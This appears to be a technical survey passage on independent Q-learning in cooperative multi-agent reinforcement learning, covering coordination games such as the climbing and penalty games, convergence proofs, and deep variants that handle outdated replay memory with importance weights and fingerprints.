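IQL's 97% in the penalty game took careful tuning. The agents chose actions with the same temperature formula as Tan's hunters. The temperature started at 5,000 and was multiplied by a constant after each of 3,000 plays. With a constant of 0.9, the agents never found the best joint action. They found it in 61.7% of runs with 0.99, 84% with 0.995, 96.6% with 0.997, and only 73.4% with 0.998. At 0.9, the temperature falls to 1 after about 80 plays, long before the agents have learned much. At 0.997, that takes about 2,800 plays. At 0.998, the temperature is still about 12 when the run stops, so the agents probably had too little time to settle. The starting temperature hardly mattered. With a constant of 0.995, cutting it from 5,000 to 100 left success at about 85%.

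Independent learners failed completely at the penalty game with the fast schedule but nearly solved it with 0.997, so an experiment that tried only one of these settings would have been misleading. Even with tuning, IQL's best result in the climbing game was 16%.

The five-agent result does not isolate the effect of noise, because the noisy version of the game also made the inferior option nearly as good as the best one. The game gives a reward of 10 if at least half the agents choose a and the rest choose c, but −100 if too few choose a. Choosing b and c in the right proportions gives a safe 2. In the noisy version, the 2 became 12 or 6 with equal probability, which averages 9. Recursive FMQ still worked well in this version, but IQL mostly did not. With noisy rewards, IQL's success rate fell from 98% with three agents to 6% with four.

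Boutilier's game has several states. One agent first chooses between a safe route with a reward of 7 and a route on which both agents must then match their actions to get a higher reward or else receive a penalty $k$. With no penalty for a mismatch, IQL always found the better route. With a penalty of 100, it took the safe one in 94% of runs. To make the comparison fair, Matignon and colleagues gave every method the same fixed exploration rate, 5% per agent, and the same learning rate for better-than-expected outcomes. But a fixed exploration rate favors methods that don't depend on declining exploration. They acknowledge that a smaller learning rate might have helped IQL but would have made learning much slower.

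### Larger tasks: respectable but unstable

The same study also tested tasks closer to Tan's joint hunt. In one, two predators chase a prey on a 10 by 10 grid whose edges wrap around. To capture it, one predator must step onto the prey's cell while the other stands next to it for support. The reward is 10 for a capture and -50 for an unsupported attack or a collision between the predators. Each predator knows its partner's position and the prey's, so it has the information that Tan's independent hunters lacked.

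IQL made the fewest captures of the four methods, and its policies kept shifting. After 10,000 training trials, hysteretic learners and WoLF-PHC each made about 40 captures in 1,000 steps. WoLF-PHC changes its policy quickly when it does badly and slowly when it does well. IQL also incurred the fewest penalties, with 2,325 over the last 1,000 test trials compared with 3,333 for hysteretic learning. This fits the pattern in the matrix games, since an agent that averages over its partner's mistakes learns to avoid the risky joint action.

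With four predators on a 7 by 7 grid, the agents could perceive one another only coarsely, and the ranking of the algorithms changed. IQL needed more than 5,000 trials to make its first captures but then improved quickly, faster than hysteretic learning. WoLF-PHC had the best average, but in two of its five runs it had caught nothing after 10,000 trials. This task rewarded surrounding the prey and did not penalize failed attempts, so the agents had no penalties to steer them away from the good outcome.

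The largest test had 270 agents, each controlling one small actuator on a 9 by 30 surface. Together they had to push an object to a goal without letting it touch two of the edges. After 300 trials, IQL needed about 20 steps where a perfect run takes 3, and the object hit the edges about four times per trial. Its policies were again unstable. Each agent explored only once in 2,000 steps, but with 270 agents, at least one explored in about 13% of steps. Hysteretic learning did about as well as IQL, and WoLF-PHC was stable but slow.

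Matignon and colleagues attribute this fairly good result to the small number of agents that interact. At most 16 actuators touch or border the object at any moment, and the rest have no effect. A two-player climbing game can be harder for independent learners than a surface with 270 agents, because each player's choice in the climbing game changes the payoff of the other's choice.

### Q-learning against more sophisticated rivals

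Claus and Boutilier chose games that are hard for independent learners. By contrast, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, sampled 600 two-player games from 13 generators, programs that produce games of a given type. They had 11 algorithms play every game in every pairing, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and they scored the last 10,000. Many of the games were not cooperative, including price competition between firms, the traveller's dilemma and a war of attrition.

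The Q-learner was independent, whereas several other algorithms had the full payoff table or computed equilibria. On a scale from 0 to 1, Q-learning earned the highest average reward, 0.714. A gradient-based method called RVσ(t) earned 0.710, which was not significantly less, and both did significantly better than all the others. Random play earned 0.480. Q-learning was the best or one of the best algorithms on 10 of the 13 generators. It also did better against a copy of itself than any other algorithm did against its own copy, which is the closest setting to a team of independent learners.

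Minimax-Q, which learns values for joint actions, was among the weakest. It chooses actions on the assumption that the other agent is trying to minimize its reward, so its poor performance is not evidence against using joint-action values in a team.

Zawadzki and colleagues took most of the competing algorithms' settings from the original papers and warn that tuning might have changed the results, whereas Q-learning had only three parameters, all easy to set. After RVσ(t) performed very poorly in early trials, they replaced its published settings, and it then finished level with Q-learning.

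The games were also less likely than the climbing game to trap Q-learning in an inferior equilibrium, because 58.5% of them had only one equilibrium. Q-learning missed the top group on three generators, including the Minimum Effort Game. In that game, a player's reward rises with the lowest effort either player chooses and falls with the player's own effort, so high effort gives the highest reward if both choose it but lowers a player's reward if the other does not. One of the algorithms that did better there computes the equilibrium that gives it the highest reward and always plays its part in it, leaving the other player to adapt.

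## What has been proved about independent learners

Claus and Boutilier's theorem covers games with a single state, and it guarantees only that the agents end up at some equilibrium. Later proofs cover tasks with many states, but each one changes the algorithm, restricts the task, or does both. No proof covers the form of IQL used in benchmark papers.

### Why the single-agent proof does not carry over

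For a single agent, Q-learning provably finds the best policy. The proof rests on an operator $F$, which takes a table of values and returns the table that one exact update of every entry would produce:

$$F(Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q(s',b)$$

If two tables differ by at most $d$ in any entry, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after applying $F$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a gap of 10 shrinks to at most 9 after one application and below 1 after 22. Repeating $F$ therefore brings every starting table to the same end point, where the highest entry in each state gives the best action. Q-learning approximates $F$ using sampled rewards and transitions. It converges to the same end point with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed.

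The argument holds only if every visit to a state and action draws on the same probabilities. An independent learner with fixed teammates meets this condition because its $P_i$ never changes. Once the teammates learn, $P_i$ changes, which changes $F$ and the table that the updates move toward.

*The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) made the objection more precise. An environment is Markovian if the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what happens next. The left-or-right matching game has only one state, but it is not Markovian for our agent when its partner is learning. If our agent has gone left for the last fifty rounds, the partner has probably learned to go left too, so going left now probably earns 10. If our agent has gone right for fifty rounds, going left now probably earns 0. The state and action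 are the same in both cases, but the probabilities differ because of what our agent did earlier. The paper gives formal conditions for this to happen. Different histories must lead the teammates to different policies, and the teammates' actions must have effects that the agent can observe.

Without the proof, it is unclear what independent Q-learners will do. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) cites two results for matrix games. Q-learners can oscillate forever in Shapley's game, where the players' interests conflict, but two Q-learners that share a payoff converge if they use the temperature formula with a small constant temperature. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) reports that Leonardos and Piliouras later proved that the policies of Q-learners settle in cooperative matrix games. Arslan and Yüksel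 knew of no analytical result, positive or negative, about standard Q-learning in games with several states.

### Optimistic learners in games without chance

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave independent learners a guarantee of the best joint policy in tasks with many states. Their distributed Q-learning replaces the running average with a maximum:

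$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\Bigl\{\,Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s',b)\Bigr\}$$

The values start low and can only rise. Each agent blames every disappointing result on its teammates and ignores it.

The proof compares these small tables with the table of joint values $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ that a centralised learner would have built from the same experience. At every step, agent $i$'s entry for $a_i$ equals the highest joint value that contains $a_i$:

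$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \max_{a_{-i}} Q(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

In the climbing game, A's values become 11, 7 and 6, and B's become 11, 7 and 5, so each agent ranks its part of the best joint action first. The seven agents with six actions each from the earlier example would together store 42 values per state and still have the information needed to choose the best joint action.

The agents need a second rule for choosing between actions with equal values. In the penalty game, the first and third actions both reach a value of 10 for both agents, but if one agent settles on the first and the other on the third, the team receives the penalty. Each agent therefore stores a current action for each state and replaces it only when its highest value in that state goes up. If the agents first earn 10 by both playing the first action, both highest values rise in the same round, and both agents store that action.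 When they later try the third action together, they earn 10 again, which is no improvement, so neither switches. Matignon and colleagues also point out that a teammate's exploration can't ruin what an agent has already learned. In their tests, agents that kept exploring at a constant rate still found the best joint action in every run of the penalty and climbing games.

The guarantee holds only if rewards and transitions are deterministic. In the partially stochastic climbing game, where the joint action (a1, b1) gives a reward of either 14 or 0, the optimistic value of a1 rises to 14 the first time the agents receive that reward and never falls. Making this one reward random reduced distributed Q-learning's success rate in the climbing game from 100% to 7%.

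Riedmiller's robot-soccer team ran into this limit immediately. In *Karlsruhe Brainstormers*, Riedmiller, Merke and colleagues (2001) describe the algorithm as one for deterministic environments, with an extension to stochastic ones still in development. In the meantime, they trained two attackers with heuristic modifications of single-agent Q-learning, which had no guarantee. The attackers scored in 85% of situations against one defender and 55% against two, compared with 35% and 10% for a hand-written policy of getting the ball and trying to score.

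Lauer and Riedmiller published a version for noisy games in 2004. Each agent keeps a list of values for each of its own actions, and the agents order their lists so that a given position refers to the same joint action in every agent's list. As Matignon and colleagues observe, the lists grow with the number of joint actions, so this version loses the small tables that made independent learning attractive.

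Jiang and Lu (2023), in *Best Possible Q-Learning*, apply this optimism more selectively. Their operator computes the expected value under each set of transition probabilities an agent could face, which depend on how its teammates behave, and takes the highest. They prove that agents applying this operator independently converge to the best joint policy, and that the same holds for a simplified operator that needs little enough computation for practical use. The expected values are hard to estimate because an agent that can't observe its teammates' actions can't directly tell which set of probabilities produced a given transition.

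*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces Lauer and Riedmiller's maximum with a softer form of optimism, which averages the exponential of the value, $e^{\beta V}$, so that high returns count for more than low ones. In the climbing game, with $\beta = 1$ and a random partner, this gives a0 a value of $\ln\bigl[(e^{11} + e^{-30} + e^{0})/3\bigr] \approx 9.9$, compared with 5.9 for a1 and 5.2 for a2. The best action ranks first even though bad results are not ignored completely. The recursion that lets each agent learn such values in tasks with several states requires deterministic transitions, which Lauer and Riedmiller also assumed.

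### Learning in phases

Arslan and Yüksel allow randomness in the environment and instead stop the other agents' policies from changing while an agent learns. They divide learning into exploration phases. Within a phase, every agent keeps one policy fixed, apart from a small probability of a random action, and runs ordinary Q-learning on the state, its own actions and its own rewards. Each agent therefore faces a stationary problem during the phase, and the single-agent proof applies again. At the end of the phase, each agent checks whether its policy is close to a best reply to the others' policies. If it is, the agent keeps it. If not, the agent switches to a best reply with probability $1-\lambda$ and otherwise keeps its policy. The agents then learn their values afresh in the next phase.

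Inertia, the probability that an agent keeps its current action, prevents a cycle. When our two agents mismatch in the left-or-right game, the best reply for each is to switch. If both always switch, they never match. With $\lambda = 0.5$, exactly one of them switches in each phase with probability $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, so they match after two phases on average.

The theorem applies to weakly acyclic games, in which some sequence of single-agent switches to better replies leads from any deterministic joint policy to an equilibrium. Every task with a team reward is weakly acyclic, because each switch raises the shared return and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. From any starting point, the agents can reach an equilibrium in at most some number $L$ of switches, and they have at least a fixed probability $p > 0$ of making those switches over the next $L$ phases.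 If their values were perfectly accurate, the probability that they had not reached an equilibrium after $nL$ phases would be at most $(1-p)^n$, and they would stay at any equilibrium they reached. Longer phases make the values more accurate. If the phases are long enough, the agents are eventually at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, and if the phases lengthen fast enough, the agents converge to an equilibrium with probability 1.

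Arslan and Yüksel simulated a two-player repeated game with two states and two actions each, starting from all 16 joint policies and updating the policies 1,000 times. The share of time spent at an equilibrium depended strongly on phase length:

| Steps per phase | Share of policy updates at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Each agent in this game had only four values to learn. The theorem also requires the exploration rate and the tolerance for near-best replies to be below limits that depend on the game, and the agents don't know those limits in advance.

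In the original algorithm, the agents must start and end their phases together. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) drops that requirement and uses a constant learning rate, so that estimates from a teammate's old policy fade. The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no agent's phases may be longer than a fixed multiple of another's.

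### From an equilibrium to the best joint policy

An equilibrium may be a poor result, as the climbing game showed. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) gives another example, with two agents. In terms of rewards, each agent loses $a$ per step if both choose the first action, gains $a$ if both choose the second, and loses $a+1$ if they differ. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium because an agent that switches by itself loses more. With $a = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this equilibrium is worth 200 less than the one in which both choose the second action, and the gap grows without limit as $a$ increases.

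Their algorithm keeps the phases, but after each one an agent adds up the values of its current policy over all states and compares the total with its best total from a window of recent phases. If the new total is about as good, the agent behaves much as before and only very rarely tries a random policy. If it is worse, the agent tries random policies far more often. The team therefore leaves poor joint policies sooner than good ones. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the agents eventually play the best joint policy with probability as close to 1 as desired. They believe this is the first such guarantee for independent learners in team tasks with random transitions.

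The bound in the proof also shows how slow this search could be. Let $q$ be the probability that all the agents, when dissatisfied, happen to draw their parts of a given joint policy at random in the same phase. Let $g$ be the sum of the agents' probabilities of trying a random policy when satisfied. In an idealised version of the algorithm, the long-run share of time spent on the best joint policies is at least

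$$\frac{q}{q+g}$$

Suppose a dissatisfied agent tries a random policy half the time. Two agents with two states and two actions have four deterministic policies each, so $q$ is $(0.5/4)^2$, or 1 in 64. With ten states and four actions, each agent has about a million policies ($4^{10}$), and $q$ is about 1 in 4.4 trillion. Agents may find the best policy much sooner through best replies, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them.

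Brafman and Tennenholtz had already obtained a faster guarantee in *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2003), which shows that agents with a common interest reach a near-optimal value in polynomial time without perfect information about one another's actions. The agents all run R-max, a deterministic single-agent algorithm, so those with the same information make the same plan. But they plan for the whole team, which makes them closer to joint-action learners than to IQL.

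### Policy gradients and potential games

Independent actor-critic has a firmer basis than IQL, because the gradient of a team's return splits neatly between the agents. The joint policy is a product of individual policies, so its logarithm is a sum, and only one term of that sum contains agent $i$'s parameters $\psi_i$. If $G$ is the team's total reward in an episode, the gradient of its expected value $J$ is

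$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,G \sum_t \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\Bigr]$$

Agent $i$ can estimate the gradient of the joint return with respect to its own policy parameters from its own history, its own actions and the team reward. When all agents take a small step along their gradients at once, their combined update follows the gradient of the joint return. Teammates' learning makes an independent Q-learner's target nonstationary, but here their updates are part of the same gradient step.

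*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* applied this property to agents that share a payoff but have different, incomplete views of the world. Its distributed gradient method finds a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change improves, but is not guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, obtained rates of convergence for a wider class of games. A Markov potential game has a single function $\Phi$ that tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever one agent alone changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$,

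$$\Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) = V^i_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - V^i_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

where $V^i_s$ is agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$. With a team reward, $\Phi$ is simply the team's return. In these games, independent learners that follow exact gradients reach an $\epsilon$-Nash policy, from which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing alone, within a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. With gradients estimated from sampled episodes, and some constant exploration to keep the estimates from varying too wildly, the bound is $1/\epsilon^6$. Cutting $\epsilon$ by a factor of ten multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by a million.

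The proof first shows that separate steps by the agents are the same as one step up $\Phi$, and that these steps lead to a point where $\Phi$ is nearly flat. At a flat point, each agent's policy is the best it can do with the others held fixed, as in single-agent learning, so the joint policy reached is an approximate equilibrium. It may not be the best joint policy, because a team can have several equilibria with different values, whereas in single-agent learning every flat point is optimal. In the climbing game, agents that start from random play and follow exact gradients take the same path as the Q-learners and stop at a payoff of 7.

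*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that the natural gradient, which rescales each step, converges to an equilibrium. The natural gradient was also faster than the ordinary gradient in two experiments. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lowers the bound on iterations to the order of $1/\epsilon$, the same as for a single agent, if each agent can evaluate its policy exactly. *Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2022) proves steady improvement for an independent actor-critic method that limits its updates and is closely related to IPPO. None of these results guarantees the best joint policy.

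### V-learning

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) takes non-stationarity as given. Each agent keeps only a value $V(s)$ for each state and picks its actions with an adversarial bandit algorithm, which is designed to do well even if an opponent changes the payoffs from round to round. The changes caused by a learning teammate can be no worse for the agent than those such an opponent could make.

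V-learning has a bound on the number of episodes it needs, which the survey of fully decentralised methods contrasts with Arslan and Yüksel's long-run guarantee. The bound grows with the largest number of actions that any one agent has. For the team of seven agents, that number is 6, while the number of joint actions is 279,936.

V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but in games with more players or mixed interests it finds only a weaker solution, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents follow a joint plan, and no agent would gain on average by deciding beforehand to ignore it. Every Nash equilibrium meets this standard, so a team stuck at 7 in the climbing game meets it too. To carry out the plan, the agents also need a shared source of random numbers, which agents in most benchmarks lack.

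### What the agents must be able to observe

| Result | What each agent observes | Main further condition | What the team reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Q-learning | Full state | No chance in rewards or transitions | Best joint policy |
| Arslan and Yüksel | Full state | Long phases with fixed policies | An equilibrium |
| Yongacoglu and colleagues | Full state | Long phases, very rare random changes | Best joint policy, with high probability |
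| Leonardos and colleagues | Full state | Small simultaneous steps | An approximate equilibrium |
| V-learning | Full state | Shared random numbers | A coarse correlated equilibrium |
| *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* | Own observations | Shared payoff | A local optimum |

Full observation is realistic in some applications. Yongacoglu and colleagues give the example of the actuator surface that Matignon's group used, where an overhead camera tracks the object and every control unit receives its position. A unit in a StarCraft battle observes only what is inside its field of view. Such an agent could use its whole history in place of the state, but with four actions and five possible observations per step there are $20^9$, or 512 billion, histories after nine steps. A proof that requires many visits to each entry gives no practical guarantee in that case. The Q-learning proofs also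 assume a separate entry for every state and action, which neural networks do not have. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* extends the gradient results to approximate values, but still assumes that the agents observe the state.

### From "no guarantee" to "does not work"

By 2017, when deep multi-agent benchmarks began to appear, IQL had no general guarantee of finding the best joint policy and was known to fail in some small games. That was a fair reason to try other methods, but the stronger claim that independent learners don't work needed evidence about the task at hand. Convergence theorems give sufficient conditions for success, and an algorithm may do well when those conditions don't hold, as the soccer attackers did.

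The theory also supported centralised methods less than the contrast suggests. A centralised Q-learner with a table of joint values does have the single-agent guarantee, because the team is then one agent in a stationary environment. That guarantee does not cover the deep methods that beat IQL in benchmarks, because they kept no such table. An actor-critic method with a centralised critic still trains separate policies by gradient ascent on the team's return, so it can stop at the same inferior equilibria as independent learners. A better critic may make learning steadier, but in the climbing game the policies would still converge to the equilibrium with a payoff of 7.

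## Independent Q-learning with neural networks and the replay problem

Researchers were training independent Q-learners with neural networks in the 1990s and got good early results, although the convergence proofs for Q-learning do not cover such networks. Problems arose with deep Q-learning after 2013, because it trains the network on stored experience, which goes out of date as an agent's teammates learn.

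### Elevator cars that learned separately

Crites and Barto (1996), in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated the afternoon rush in a ten-storey building, when most passengers want to go down to the lobby. Four Q-learning agents each controlled one car. As a car approached a floor, its agent chose whether to stop or continue. Fixed rules settled everything else; for example, a car could not pass a floor where a passenger wanted to get off. All four agents received the same penalty, which grew with the squared waiting times of the passengers.

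An agent's network had 47 inputs, 20 hidden units and two outputs, one value for stopping and one for continuing. The inputs included the call buttons, the car's own position and direction, and the positions of the other cars, so the agents could perceive where their teammates were, like Tan's more successful hunters. In one version all four agents shared a network, and in the other each had its own. Both versions trained for 60,000 hours of simulated time, which took four days of computing. Crites and Barto updated the network after every decision and describe no store of past experience.

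They compared the agents with eight hand-designed dispatching algorithms. SECTOR resembles the method in many real elevators. FIM and ESA search ahead for good plans, which takes too much computation for easy use in a real building. ESA also relies on queue lengths that a real system could not observe. The table gives average waiting times in seconds.

| Controller | Down traffic only | Some up traffic | Twice as much up traffic |
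|---|---|---|---|
| SECTOR | 21.4 | 27.3 | 30.3 |
| FIM | 16.0 | 17.9 | 20.8 |
| ESA | 15.1 | 18.0 | 20.1 |
| Agents sharing a network | 14.8 | 16.9 | 18.6 |
| Agents with separate networks | 14.7 | 16.9 | 18.8 |

The agents trained on down traffic only, so the last two columns also show how well their policies carried over to new conditions. The agents had the shortest average waits throughout, but their lead over the best planners was small. With some up traffic, FIM matched the shared network on squared waiting time, and 0.5% of passengers waited more than a minute under FIM, compared with about 1.5% under the agents.

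Crites and Barto were surprised that separate networks did as well as a shared one. They did not train a central controller, so we can't tell from their experiment whether centralised learning would have done better. But independent learners with neural networks did beat sophisticated planners on a task with a team reward, random arrivals and incomplete information.

### One deep Q-network per Pong player

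DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from screen images. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues gave each of the two players in Pong its own DQN and kept DeepMind's settings. Both players received the whole screen as input.

In ordinary Pong, the player who scores gets 1 and the other loses 1. Tampuu and colleagues also trained players under a team reward, in which both lost 1 whenever the ball went out, and under several schemes in between. After 12.5 million time steps, competing players hit the ball about 7 times per point and cooperating players about 655 times. The cooperative figure had a standard deviation of 543 because only some exchanges settled into a stable pattern, in which both players moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball horizontally. At the edge, a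 random move can push a paddle in only one direction, so exploration disrupted play less.

Long rallies appeared only when the reward was close to a full team reward. A point lasted about 6 hits when the scoring player lost 0.5 and the other lost 1, but about 410 hits when the scoring player lost 0.75.

Tampuu and colleagues did not run a centralised method, and Pong is probably an easy game for independent learners. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) found that independent algorithms did well compared with other multi-agent methods in the competitive version. The paper attributes this partly to full observation, which means a critic that sees both players' observations adds little, and partly to the fact that a player can do well just by following the ball. Because following the ball works so well, stored experience probably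 remains fairly reliable even after the other player has changed, which is not the case in many team tasks.

### Why stored experience goes out of date

A DQN agent stores each transition (the state, its action, the reward and the next state) in a replay memory. At each training step it draws a random batch from the memory and moves the network's values towards the targets $y$. Consecutive transitions in a game are nearly identical, and training on them in order can make the network unstable. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, random batches reduce the correlation between training samples and let the agent learn from each transition many times.

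When a single agent learns in a fixed environment, an old transition is still a valid sample of what the action does in that state. The agent can learn from it even after its policy has changed, because Q-learning estimates the value of acting optimally afterwards, regardless of which policy produced the data. Learning from old data can still cause problems with a neural network, but the stored outcomes are correct.

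The transitions in an independent learner's replay buffer may be out of date. Each reward and next observation depended on the teammates' policies at the time as well as the agent's own action. Those policies may since have changed, and nothing in the transition identifies them. The network may therefore train on outcomes that the same action would no longer produce.

In the left-or-right game, suppose again that the partner has gone from choosing left 90% of the time to 10%, so left is now worth 1 to our agent and right is worth 9. If three quarters of the transitions in the agent's memory date from before the change, its value for left settles at $0.75 \times 9 + 0.25 \times 1 = 7$ and its value for right at 3. The agent will keep choosing left until new transitions have displaced enough of the old ones. Without a replay memory, its value for left would fall to about 2 after it tried left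 twenty more times.

A joint-action learner can replay the same data safely because its transitions include the partner's action, and a match gives a reward of 10 regardless of when it was recorded. Value decomposition also trains on the joint action, so outdated experience probably harms it less than it harms IQL. A benchmark that gives every method the same large replay memory therefore probably puts IQL at a disadvantage.

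Foerster and colleagues cite two early deep multi-agent papers that worked around the problem, one by disabling replay and the other by keeping only a short memory of recent experience. Both approaches give up some of the benefit of reusing data. When rewards are rare, a short memory may also discard the few successful episodes before the agents have learned from them.

### Importance weights and fingerprints

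Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways to keep a full replay memory. One corrects old transitions with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating an average under one set of probabilities from data collected under another. When an agent stores a transition, it also stores the probability that its teammates' policies gave to the actions they took. At replay, it weights the squared error by how likely the teammates would be to take those actions now:

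$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum w \,\bigl(y_i - Q_i(s, a_i)\bigr)^2$$

In the left-or-right game, an old round in which the partner went left gets a weight of $0.1/0.9 = 0.11$, and one in which it went right gets $0.9/0.1 = 9$. With these weights, the old data for going left average to 1, the correct current value. But the result depends heavily on the 10% of old rounds in which the partner did what it now usually does. Such large weights make learning erratic, so Foerster and colleagues limited them to between 0.01 and 2. With that limit, the old data give inaccurate values of 3.3 for left and 6.7 for right, though they still rank the two actions correctly.

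The correction is exact only when every agent observes the full state. With partial observation, the teammates act on histories that also depend on everyone's earlier policies, so the importance ratio is an approximation. The correction also requires access to the teammates' policies during training, so IQL with importance weights uses pooled information and would count as CTDE under Amato's broad definition.

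The other method leaves old transitions as they are and labels them. In principle, an agent's learning problem becomes stationary if its network also receives the teammates' policies as input. Those policies have far too many weights to feed in, but the agent only has to distinguish the policies that occur in its memory. These form a single sequence during training, so a rough indication of the position in that sequence may be enough. Foerster and colleagues therefore added two numbers to each observation, the training iteration and the current exploration rate, and called them a fingerprint. In the left-or-right game, the network could then learn that left was good early in training and right is good now. Agents that follow a common schedule know both numbers without communicating.

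### The StarCraft tests

The tests used two StarCraft battles, one with three marines on each side and one with five. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemies, which always attacked. The team earned a reward at each step equal to the damage it inflicted, and a final reward equal to its units' total remaining health. To win, the marines had to take up good positions and concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and the exploration rate fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500.

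Foerster and colleagues ran the methods with a feed-forward network, which processes only the current observation, and with a recurrent network, which also keeps a summary of earlier observations.

| Method | Feed-forward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | Poor, with a marked drop late in training | Poor |
| Plain replay | Better than no replay | Better than no replay |
| Replay with importance weights | Slightly better than plain replay | No gain |
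| Replay with fingerprints | Much better than plain replay | No gain in the smaller battle, a clear gain in the larger one |

Plain replay clearly beat no replay in both battles and with both networks, although its data were out of date. Agents without a replay memory became too specialised in their current best policy once exploration fell. When they did something unusual, they reached situations whose values they had not updated for a long time. Non-stationarity made replay less efficient, but replay still helped in these tasks, so the problem was milder than the paper's description of IQL as "incompatible" with replay suggests.

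The importance weights became less effective as exploration declined. Near the end of training, most were at most about the exploration rate, so a few stored experiences had nearly all the influence. With fingerprints, the network could use the whole memory, and its value estimate for a given opening position rose smoothly as the exploration rate in the fingerprint fell. Combining the two methods brought no further gain.

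The recurrent network gained less because an agent's history already shows how far training has gone. If its teammates have been acting at random, the episode must come from early in training. To check this, Foerster and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted the exploration rate from the recurrent network's internal state halfway through an episode. The predictions were reasonably accurate even for a network trained without fingerprints.

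Foerster and colleagues' results from two small battles are good evidence that replay settings and network type change how strong an IQL baseline is. A feed-forward network with plain replay made for a weak one. They compared only versions of IQL with one another, so their tests don't show how IQL with fingerprints would have fared against a centralised method.

### Optimistic learners with a replay memory

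Hysteretic learning, which lowers values more slowly than it raises them, carries over easily to neural networks. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei, Pazis et al., 2017) combines it with recurrent Q-networks and changes how the agents sample their memories. When two joint actions are equally good, such as both agents playing the first action or both playing the second, agents that draw separate random batches may learn to prefer different actions, so their joint action fails. The paper instead has all agents replay the same time steps of the same episodes. They need to agree on a random seed beforehand but don't need to communicate during learning.

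Their agents moved on a grid that wraps around at the edges and earned a reward of 1 only if they captured their moving targets at the same time. With two agents and one target on an 8 by 8 grid, plain recurrent IQL earned 0.05 on average and the hysteretic version earned 0.76. With two targets, plain IQL was unstable on a 5 by 5 grid and learned nothing on larger ones, while the hysteretic agents learned on all of them. Sharing one network among the plain agents did not help. As in the penalty games, an agent that does its part correctly still gets nothing when its partner explores, so IQL's failure here is expected from the matrix game results.

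*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2017) did the same for lenient learning. Each stored transition included the degree of leniency that applied when the agent collected it. In the test task, two agents had to pick up an object together and carry it to one of two drop zones. One zone gave a reward of 0.8, and the other gave 1 in 60% of cases and 0.4 in the rest, an average of 0.76. Hysteretic agents chose the better zone, the one with the fixed reward, in only 42.5% of 40 runs. They had also handled noisy rewards poorly in the climbing game. Lenient agents chose it in 75% of runs with ordinary exploration and in 100% with the best settings for an exploration rule tied to leniency. The results depended a good deal on these settings. In preliminary trials with a memory that favours surprising transitions, lenient agents consistently chose the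 worse zone.

Their task also shows why a short replay memory does not always work. The agents received a reward only on delivery, and early on they picked matching moves 20% of the time, so a delivery could take thousands of steps. The replay memory held 250,000 transitions. Standard deep Q-learning failed to coordinate in many runs even on the simplest version of the task, which had no noise.

### What deep IQL means today

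In recent papers, IQL usually means a deep version with stored experience. Pina and colleagues define it as a recurrent Q-network for each agent with a replay memory and a target network, a slowly updated copy that supplies the targets. Their loss has neither importance weights nor a fingerprint. The recurrent network can partly replace the fingerprint, which may be why the omission is tolerable, though it reduced performance in the larger StarCraft battle.

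Simpler forms of independent Q-learning are also still used. *Quantum Frog* (2026) trains two agents with separate networks, memories and rewards, a setup the researchers expected to be unstable. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) gives each user of a wireless channel its own neural network to pick one of four power levels, and trains all the networks on a shared reward.

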